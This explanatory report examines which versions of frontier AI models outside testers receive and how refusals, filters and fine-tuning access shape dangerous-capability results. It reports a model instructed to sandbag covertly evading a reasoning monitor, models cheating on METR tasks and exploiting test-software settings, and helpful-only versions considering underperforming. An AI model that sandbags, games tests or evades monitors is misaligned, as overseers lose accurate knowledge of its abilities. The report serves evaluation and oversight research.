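# Whether outside testers of frontier AI models receive versions without safeguards

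## Which version of a model a tester can be given

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their strongest AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They also let outside organisations, which may be public bodies or private groups, run their own tests, often before a model goes on sale. Some of these testers look for dangerous abilities, some for weak points in the safeguards (everything that stops a model from giving harmful help), and several do both.

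A tester's findings depend on which version of the model the developer provides. The public product is a language model with several protective layers in and around it, and the developer can leave out or switch off most of them for a particular tester. The same question about growing a virus may then get a refusal from one version and a full answer from another.

Developers repeatedly name six external testers in their published accounts. METR, a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, measures how much a model can do on its own over long tasks. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who run them. SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic biological risks, tests what models know about biology and whether they share it. Irregular, a security company formerly known as Pattern Labs, tests models' ability to attack computer systems. The other two are government bodies. The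 UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute.

### From raw model to product

A developer first pretrains the model, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model already has most of the knowledge that the product will have, including anything it learned from the text about pathogens and software flaws. But it is awkward to use because it continues text rather than answering questions.

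Instruction training teaches the base model to do what users ask. The developer trains it further on examples of requests with good answers, then rewards it for answers that people or other models rate highly. This training alone does not teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of data for this training. One is example answers to imitate, such as a polite refusal to explain bomb-making. The other is pairs of answers, one harmless and one harmful, with the harmless one labeled as better. The paper also cites evidence that safety training affects a model less deeply than pretraining does, and that much of its effect is on the first few words of a response. This helps explain why people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts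 that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

The developer can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation. Using it to tell the model to decline harmful requests is the easiest safeguard to implement, though *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that training the model to decline them works better.

The remaining layers are separate from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes recent examples. For higher-risk uses, a filter reads the model's activations, the internal signals it computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user for another check, then either blocks it or lets it continue. Every conversation also passes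 through a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model compares those with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones.

When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may also review its history, tighten the blocking, or suspend or ban the user. The reasoning is that someone who wanted to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one bad answer matters less than a long run of them.

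The shipped version, which has all the safeguards that ordinary users meet, comes last. Some customers meet fewer safeguards than others. OpenAI gives vetted security workers a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. With it, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of a set of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate a security flaw), compared with 2.4% under the standard setting. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more for accounts that it considers risky.

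### Where each version comes from

A developer could give a tester the base model, but most tests require a model that follows instructions. Testers more often get a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. A checkpoint may come from before or after safety training, so calling a model a checkpoint doesn't indicate whether it has been trained to refuse requests.

A helpful-only version follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. If safety training comes after helpfulness training, as in the simple sequence above, the developer can save a helpful-only copy just before safety training begins. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may instead train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. No earlier copy without refusals then exists, and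 the developer has to make a helpful-only version specially for testing.

Switching off the filters that read prompts, answers and activations is much easier, since they are separate from the model. The tester then works with the same weights as the public. This version still refuses whatever its safety training taught it to refuse, so it is quite different from a helpful-only model, although reports can describe either as a model "without safeguards".

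Testers can also be given fine-tuning access to any of these versions. This lets them train the model further on their own data, for example to make it better at a task or less likely to refuse requests.

Many sources call several of these versions "pre-mitigation". Bowen and colleagues use that term only for a model that refuses nothing, and they found that companies' usage was looser. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused. Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. To interpret a pre-mitigation result, a reader therefore has to find out which safeguards were off.

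### Two questions that need different versions

A capability test measures what the model could do for someone if its safeguards failed or were absent. A safeguard test checks whether the shipped version's defences hold against someone trying to beat them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a developer uses capability tests to find out whether it needs safeguards, and red teaming (deliberate attack by friendly testers) to find out whether those safeguards suffice.

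The case for testing a model without its safeguards is that they can fail or be removed. A user may find a jailbreak, a customer may use the developer's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away, or a thief may copy the weights and run the model with no filters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities, to find the upper limit of the risk. In practice no test quite reaches that limit, since someone may always find a better prompt, tool or training method than the tester did.

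The shipped version is poorly suited to this purpose, because when it refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical, rarely written-down knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's warning line for this test is 80%, a score based on experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63.3%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. Depending on how those responses are scored, the model is well below the line or well above it, and the only way to narrow the range is to test a version that answers the questions.

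If a helpful-only version writes out a dangerous laboratory protocol, the tester learns that the model can produce one, but not whether the public product would have refused or whether a filter would have caught the text.

Bowen and colleagues consider how a developer can release a model, depending on whether it has dangerous abilities and how strong its refusals are. A model with no dangerous abilities and strong refusals is probably safe to release in any form, even with downloadable weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses weakly, the developer can still release it, but the weak refusals are a warning to improve its safeguards before building a stronger model. A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be acceptable in a service that the developer controls, provided that the developer guards the weights and doesn't let customers tamper with them. If a dangerous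 model has weak refusals, the developer should hold it back until it has better safeguards. A tester with only the shipped version cannot tell whether a model that refuses has dangerous abilities, and a tester with only the helpful-only version cannot tell how well a dangerous model is guarded.

A tester who jailbreaks the shipped version shows that its safeguards have a hole and learns something about what the model can do without them. But a jailbreak can make the model worse at the task, so the results may understate its ability. OpenAI checks for this loss when it rates how serious a jailbreak is. If the jailbreak fails, the tester learns little about the model's ability. Attempting a jailbreak also takes time that could be spent measuring that ability.

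New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a safeguard test that finds none gives only a lower bound on the harm a determined attacker could do, as Bowen and colleagues note. One remedy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is to give friendly attackers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser filter thresholds, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

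UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore asks for both a helpful-only model and the model that the developer intends to release, along with the ability to turn the safeguards on and off and access to fine-tuning. The table shows what each version is useful for.

| Version | Safeguards missing | What a test of it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | All of them, along with instruction training | What knowledge pretraining put into the model | What a usable assistant could do with that knowledge |
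| Checkpoint from during training | Depends on when the developer saved it | How an ability grows, and whether it is nearing a danger line | Whether the released model behaves the same way |
| Helpful-only version | Trained refusals, and usually filters | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether the safeguards hold |
| Filters off, refusals on | Filters | How much the trained refusals stop by themselves | Abilities behind the refusals, and the strength of the filters |
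| Shipped version | None | Whether the safeguards hold against an outside attacker | What the model could do without them |
| Any version with fine-tuning access | Those of the version, plus any that training wears away | What a thief or a customer could bring out with further training | Whether an ordinary user could reach the same abilities |

For its tests of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards, according to OpenAI. It ran its capability tests with the production filters off. For the safeguard test, it used a configuration with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Neither figure measures the model's ability in biology.

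Readers also need to know which version produced a developer's own results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days before the release, included scores for writing exploits and noted that they came from the Daybreak Blue setting, not the default product. The scores are evidence of the model's ability, but they don't show what an ordinary subscriber could get.

### Depth of access is a separate scale

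Much of the writing on external testing instead sorts access by how much of a model's internals the tester can see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. They added a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, data and other information about how the developer built the model.

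*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adapts the first three categories to tests for dangerous abilities and lists what belongs in each.

- Black-box access covers ordinary prompting before release, checkpoints, helpful-only models, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning that it writes before its answer), and the ability to switch filters on and off.
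- Grey-box access adds unfiltered fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind those words, a view of some internal activations, and the filters' verdicts on each prompt and answer.
- White-box access adds the power to view and change all the activations, access to gradients (the signals that show how a change in the weights would alter the output), fine-tuning towards any goal that the tester can write as a formula, and direct inspection of the filters.

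Each deeper level of access has its uses. With word probabilities, for example, a tester can estimate how often a model would answer a question correctly without running it hundreds of times. The boundaries between levels are not settled. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues repeat that definition in their text, but their table lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom formula as white-box.

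Testing a helpful-only model counts as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because the tester still only types prompts and reads answers. One tester may therefore have black-box access to a model with no safeguards, while another has much deeper access to a model with all of them running. Both situations arose with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio received a helpful-only checkpoint, which would count as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' list. Four private red-teaming firms received what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which is usually considered deeper, but they met far more resistance because they attacked the model with its safeguards in place. They could see which stage of the defences had blocked them.

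Depth of access and removal of safeguards are therefore separate, and a term like "black-box testing" describes only the first. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for the EU's Code of Practice are based on these categories, so they also leave safeguards unspecified. Deeper access can still lead to fewer safeguards, because a tester who can fine-tune the released model on unfiltered data can often remove its refusals.

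Research on how much deeper access to a model helps testers has mostly not addressed safeguards. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with progressively deeper access to a model, starting from its output, and with varying amounts of data and computing power. When the task was to catch four language models lying, only the first step into the hidden layers made a crucial difference. For measuring bias in small classifiers, extra data and computing power helped more than deeper access. None of the tasks measured a dangerous ability that a model's refusals could hide. The trade-offs may therefore not apply to a tester who has the shipped version and needs a helpful-only one.

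Two testers with the same version may still differ in how long they have it, what the developer tells them about it, and how much they are allowed to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers and testers generally negotiate these terms case by case, under strict confidentiality, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the tester was.

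## Testing with filters switched off and refusals removed

Testing the public version can leave an outsider unsure which model produced the answers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that diverted risky-looking requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated independent testing. In the coding tool Claude Code, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. Most testers used the programming interface (API) instead, where flagged requests were refused. They could then count the task as a failure, which understates Fable 5's ability, or let Opus 4.8 try it, which mixes the abilities of two models.

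A developer can avoid this problem for a chosen tester by switching off the filters. The model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse, so for some tasks the developer also has to supply a helpful-only version.

### Filters off, refusals on

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. Yet when Anthropic sent it 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, ten times each and without the extra production safeguards, it refused 90.3% of the time. It also refused about 86% of harmful tasks in a test that gave it control of a computer. Turning off a filter doesn't remove these refusals, because they come from the weights.

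SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI provided the checkpoints and switched off the API's biological filter for the whole period. SecureBio ran four written tests, two sets of tasks that required the model to use software tools, a set of prompts to check refusals, and about 22 hours of open conversation.

It gave the written tests to the later of the two checkpoints, at a very high reasoning setting:

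- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, some with images. The checkpoint scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had seen.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test asks similar questions about standard laboratory methods. The checkpoint scored 56.2%.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. The checkpoint scored 64.7%.
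- World Class Bio has 96 open questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. The checkpoint scored 53.2%.

The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who answered only two questions on World Class Bio. Experts often took only part of a test, so the comparison is rough.

Refusals barely affected these scores, so switching off the filter was enough to measure this kind of knowledge in GPT-5.5. The checkpoint refused no questions on the virology and molecular biology tests, 0.1% on HPCT and 4.9% on World Class Bio.

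The checkpoint still refused some attempts at the practical tasks. One set, ABC-Bench, asks the model to design pieces of viral DNA that will assemble correctly, to get such pieces past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, and to program a laboratory robot. The checkpoint matched or beat OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, on all three tasks but set no records. It partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at the task of evading the checks. The other set, ABLE, has nine tasks taken from a protein-design project with both legitimate and harmful uses. The checkpoint refused often on most of them. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged it to be on a par with other leading models, but warned that the small number of unrefused attempts made it difficult to draw conclusions.

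Refusals also limited the conversations. Three biologists with PhDs found that both checkpoints would discuss dangerous topics in general terms but withhold the practical details. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened a refusal. But two of the biologists couldn't find the limits of the models' knowledge in the areas of virology they specialised in, because the models refused so often.

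SecureBio also reported that it had made no systematic attempt to jailbreak the checkpoints, so it couldn't say whether the refusals would hold against a determined user. Its refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. The checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on, so the comparison is little evidence of how the finished product would behave. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio ran BioTIER after a limited release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and a correct response rate of 99% on safe ones.

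### Scoring a model that refuses

When a model refuses some of the questions in a test, the tester has to decide how to score the refusals. Suppose the model answers a share *c* of all the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*. There are three common ways to calculate its score.

- The raw score is *c*, which treats every refusal as a wrong answer.
- SecureBio's refusal-corrected score is *c* / (1 − *r*), the share of correct answers among the questions that the model didn't refuse.
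- OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score is *c* + *r*, which treats every refusal as a correct answer.

SecureBio's formula in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. OpenAI's formula assumes that the model would have got all the refused questions right, and OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score can never be lower than the raw score or higher than OpenAI's adjusted score.

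OpenAI's and SecureBio's methods of adjusting for refusals give different scores on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote the questions from their own work so that a model couldn't find the answers online. GPT-6 Astra's raw score was 48.44%, and its refusal-adjusted score was 63.46%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in the adjusted score, so Astra refused about 15% of the questions. SecureBio's method, which leaves out refused questions, would give 57.0%. Someone who mistook 63.46% for that kind of score would calculate a refusal rate of 24%. All three scores are well above OpenAI's warning line of 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs.

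The table shows the same calculation for all four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The refusal rates and the scores excluding refusals are calculated from OpenAI's two published figures, assuming that refusals count as zero in the raw score.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Raw score | Share refused | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | Warning line |
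|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 26.7% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 15.0% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The verdict depends on the method only for the tacit-knowledge test. On its 60 questions, Astra's percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 that it refused or deliberately left incomplete. Astra would need 10 of those 16 to reach the warning line of 48 right answers, and guessing at random among the four options would give it about four. Whether it reaches the line therefore depends on whether it knew the answers it withheld. Its 38 right answers on the other 44 questions suggest that it probably did.

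GPT-5.4 was even closer to the 80% line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 65% on the same test before adjustment and 83.8% after. If the refused questions are left out instead, its score is almost exactly 80%.

Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, but it works poorly for comparing models because the score rises when a model refuses more. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability.

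SecureBio's method has a different weakness, because models don't refuse questions at random and the ones they answer may be easier or harder than the full set. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions and more than half of the molecular biology test, yet it scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the questions it answered. Opus 4 may have been exceptionally good at biology, or may have answered only the easiest and most innocent questions. SecureBio marked such results on its charts as based on few answers.

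Smaller differences in refusal rates can change a ranking too. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%, ahead of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 53.2%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would drop to about 48% and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint would be ahead. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered, though those are likely to be the least dangerous.

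These methods all require the tester to recognise a refusal, but models often state a refusal and then partly help anyway. In one ABLE task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint had to recommend a design tool for a project with a potentially harmful goal. It declined, then listed several tools suitable for people with other goals, and the list included correct answers. In the planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's corrected score leaves out every run that contains a refusal statement, even when the model went on to solve part of the task, so the score misses ability that the model showed in those runs.

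The opposite mistake happens when a model gives a vague answer without saying that it is holding back. A grader may take it for an honest attempt and mark it wrong, which makes the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI uses automated probes to find refusals in its biology tests, and on the tacit-knowledge test it also counts "safe completions", answers that the model has deliberately kept incomplete. Any that the probes miss would lower both of its scores.

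A model that gives wrong answers on purpose is even harder to spot, and neither way of adjusting for refusals would correct for those answers. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by telling it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had held back. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can underperform covertly, but not that it does so by choice.

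Refusals disrupt long tasks the most. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing at each of a project's 20 steps, only about 36% of attempts will reach the end, even if the model could do every step. Testers who exclude the attempts that ended in a refusal are left with only those in which the model happened not to refuse. SecureBio's ABLE avoids some of this problem by testing the stages of a project separately. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best results so far on every ABLE task it would attempt, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. The results therefore show that it could do much of the work, but not whether it could have planned and finished the whole project by itself.

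### How developers make a helpful-only version

A helpful-only version, which OpenAI and its testers also call "railfree", avoids most of these scoring problems.

To produce a version without refusals, a developer can save a copy of the model from before safety training. It can also repeat the later stages of training from the same starting point, leaving out the examples and rewards that teach refusal, or train the finished model to comply by rewarding full answers to requests it used to refuse.

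All of these methods can change more than refusals. A copy from before safety training lacks whatever the model learned afterwards, which may include better reasoning or tool use. Repeating the later stages without the safety examples means training on different data, and even runs on the same data can turn out differently. Training a finished model to comply can weaken some of its skills or improve others. A tester who compares the shipped version with a helpful-only one may therefore be comparing models that differ in ability as well as in willingness to comply.

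In June 2026, Anthropic reported tests of two versions of Claude Mythos 5. It used an earlier helpful-only version for expert red teaming, automated tests about known biological weapons, and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, because the final model would have refused too much. It used the final model for automated tests about new kinds of weapons, where refusals weren't a problem. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never directly compared the two versions, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the conclusions about known weapons depend on it.

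Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks. It saw the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally do so. Anthropic didn't think this affected its conclusions in either case.

Experts who red teamed Mythos 5.1 generally used a helpful-only version from earlier in training. They found that the model made overconfident plans, got quantities wrong by factors of ten and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final model, but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. It also listed poor technical calibration, meaning confidence that doesn't match accuracy, among the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below its higher danger threshold for biology. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare experts a team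 would need to develop a new biological weapon. If the faults came partly from the way Anthropic made the helpful-only version, the red teaming may have made the final model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic had other evidence for its decision, including the model's lack of original ideas, and said it was somewhat uncertain about the judgement.

Readers can only allow for such effects if they know which version produced each result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM. Under STREAM, developers should state, among other things, the exact version they tested and which safeguards were active. Even a detailed report can be confusing on this point. Anthropic introduces its findings on the biological and other catastrophic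 risks of Mythos 5.1 by stating that all the evaluations used the final version, but two pages later it explains that several of the biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only version.

### What happens to scores when refusals go

The most direct way to measure how much refusals lower a score is to give the same test to the model with and without safeguards. OpenAI used to publish such pairs of scores more routinely. Its system cards for o1 in December 2024, and for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, gave both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" scores on many of their tests for dangerous abilities. A large gap between the two suggested that refusals were lowering the score. Its 2026 cards more often give a single model's score with and without the adjustment for refusals.

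The GPT-6 Astra card includes paired results for four biology tests. OpenAI uses such tests to judge whether a model could help an expert create a new biological threat. It used a helpful-only version because it had trained the shipped model to refuse many requests in this area.

| Test | Shipped line | Helpful-only | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on the human protein SHP2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
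| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammal cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

In the SHP2 test, the model gets laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutated proteins and predicts the results for the rest. In the coronavirus test, it predicts how well three bat viruses get into cells carrying the receptors of 35 mammals. In the third test, it predicts which mutations will appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA. In the last test, it picks which of five similar proteins sticks to a target. OpenAI used unpublished or proprietary data for all four tests so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

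Removing refusals made little difference to the scores. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests, slightly worse on SHP2, and equally badly on protein binding. Neither version scored near a warning threshold. A lack of refusals can't by itself make a model worse at predicting laboratory results, so the lower SHP2 score reflects either a small difference in skill between the versions or chance. The small gains on the other two tests could have the same explanation.

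The most likely reason for the similar scores is that the shipped model rarely refused these tasks. They look like ordinary data analysis, and OpenAI chose some of them as safe substitutes for dangerous work. This explanation fits Anthropic's finding that its own tests of predicting and designing genetic sequences didn't provoke refusals from Mythos 5, which is why it used the final model for them.

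Comparing a model's standard and helpful-only versions can also rule out refusals as the cause of a surprising result. Astra scored zero on the protein-binding test, although the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's helpful-only version also scored zero, so refusals did not explain the result. OpenAI separately found that some unfinished checkpoints had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many of the five proteins would bind. It has now retired the test.

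Equal scores don't prove that two versions have equal ability, since a test may be too hard, too easy or too coarse to separate them. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an easier form of the virology test, which had one correct option per question. When SecureBio required them to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Astra's two zeros on protein binding may hide a similar difference.

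GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ReproBAIT allow another comparison. In this SecureBio test, the model rebuilds a biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it, and the score is the share of the original tool's published performance that the rebuilt tool achieves. SecureBio reported 82% for the version that represented the planned release, and OpenAI's card gives 85% for the helpful-only version. The gap is again small on a task that looks like normal research.

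For software work, other problems can matter much more than refusals. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and published one set of estimates without separate scores for the two. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of its figures a robust measurement. Testing a railfree version doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it came from the model exploiting the tests rather than refusing to do them.

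If the two versions in a pair perform alike on tasks that neither refuses, the helpful-only version is a more believable stand-in for the shipped model on tasks that the shipped model refuses. Astra's four pairs provide some evidence of this kind for biology. Anthropic had no such comparison for Mythos 5.

### Tasks that the shipped version declines

A helpful-only version is most useful when the released version gives testers no answers to score. SecureBio asks developers for two versions, one as close as possible to the planned release and one without filters or safety training, and then discloses which it used for each test.

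SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it needs both versions. In one test, the model has to design genetic sequences that get past the screening commercial DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous material. The version planned for release refused outright, as did other leading models with safeguards. The railfree version set a new record and found a known way around one commercial screening system in the large majority of its attempts, though SecureBio added that a criminal would find the method inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the planned release, even with its filters off, it would have learned only that the model refuses this task when asked directly, and not whether it can do it.

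Switching off the filters alone may be growing less useful as safety training gets stronger. A few months earlier, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint had refused 23% of attempts at a similar screening task, which left enough answers to estimate its ability. Testers can't make that estimate when a model refuses every attempt.

SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra come from several versions, and OpenAI's card identifies most of them. The knowledge scores come from a pre-release checkpoint that could still refuse with its filters off, and SecureBio corrected them by leaving refused questions out:

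- Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test and 57.7% on a newer edition of it, the highest scores that SecureBio had recorded on either.
- It scored 65.9% on the human pathogen test, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5%.
- It scored 61.6% on World Class Bio, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6%.

The drop on World Class Bio might mean that Astra has less knowledge of very specialised biology than its predecessor, or that the two models refused different questions. A score from the helpful-only version would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

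The helpful-only checkpoint produced the other main results. On ReproBAIT, it reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The higher figures for Sol given earlier come from a different set of results and aren't comparable. OpenAI doesn't label the 69% as a helpful-only result, though it labels another result that way in the same account. Part of the 14-point gain may therefore come from comparing a helpful-only version with one that isn't, although Sol's own two versions differed by only about three points.

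The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored almost the same, 0.728 and 0.726, on Advanced Screening Evasion, SecureBio's harder test of getting past DNA screening. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks for both its strategy and evading the screening. SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable that approach would be, and left open whether it would work in a laboratory. Both the helpful-only and the ordinary checkpoint did well on a protein-design task, and were the first models SecureBio had tested that produced usable designs within its limits on time and computing power.

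OpenAI already treated Astra as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and none of these results moved it into a higher risk category for biology. The helpful-only scores on OpenAI's own tests stayed below the thresholds for the next level.

Anthropic's own tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns show a clearer effect on a risk judgement. Anthropic has two danger levels for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the technical work of a campaign that normally needs several skilled people. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build and exploit personal trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

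Anthropic put the model in a simulated set of social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting speed to test whether the model could adapt. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score at the hardest level.

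The fully trained Mythos 5.1 refused to take part. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 on the voting scenario and 28.5 on the division scenario, both within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. In July 2026, Anthropic had concluded that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run such an operation by itself. Anthropic gives scores of 23.5 and 26.0 for that version. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could no longer rule out Tier 2 and classified the result as inconclusive.

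The helpful-only version revealed a change between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic would have missed if it had tested only the fully trained models, because both would have refused. The change didn't lead Anthropic to declare that the model had reached Tier 2.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not going that far. First, Mythos 5.1 had come close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one above it. Second, Claude models simulated the people the campaigns were trying to influence, but part of the definition of Tier 2 concerns effects on real people, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether their new beliefs last. Anthropic is working on a more realistic test.

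## Testing with the ability to fine-tune the model

A helpful-only version will attempt a dangerous task but may still perform below its full ability. It may handle the tools badly, misunderstand what kind of answer the test requires, or have knowledge that none of the tester's prompts bring out. It may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A tester with fine-tuning access can train the model further to look for abilities that the earlier tests missed. METR did not have this access when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023.

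### Training a model for a test

The tester chooses an ability, collects tasks that require it, and separates the training tasks from the test tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* when they measured the hacking skills of an OpenAI model. They trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, including those for high-school and college students. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

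In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model to imitate good answers to the tasks. Someone has to write those answers or get them from another model. For a dangerous task at the edge of human knowledge, there may be nobody who can do either.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The tester doesn't need example answers, only a way to recognise success, but the model has to succeed now and then. If it solves one problem in a thousand, a batch of 640 attempts will contain no success about half the time, and training will have nothing to reinforce.

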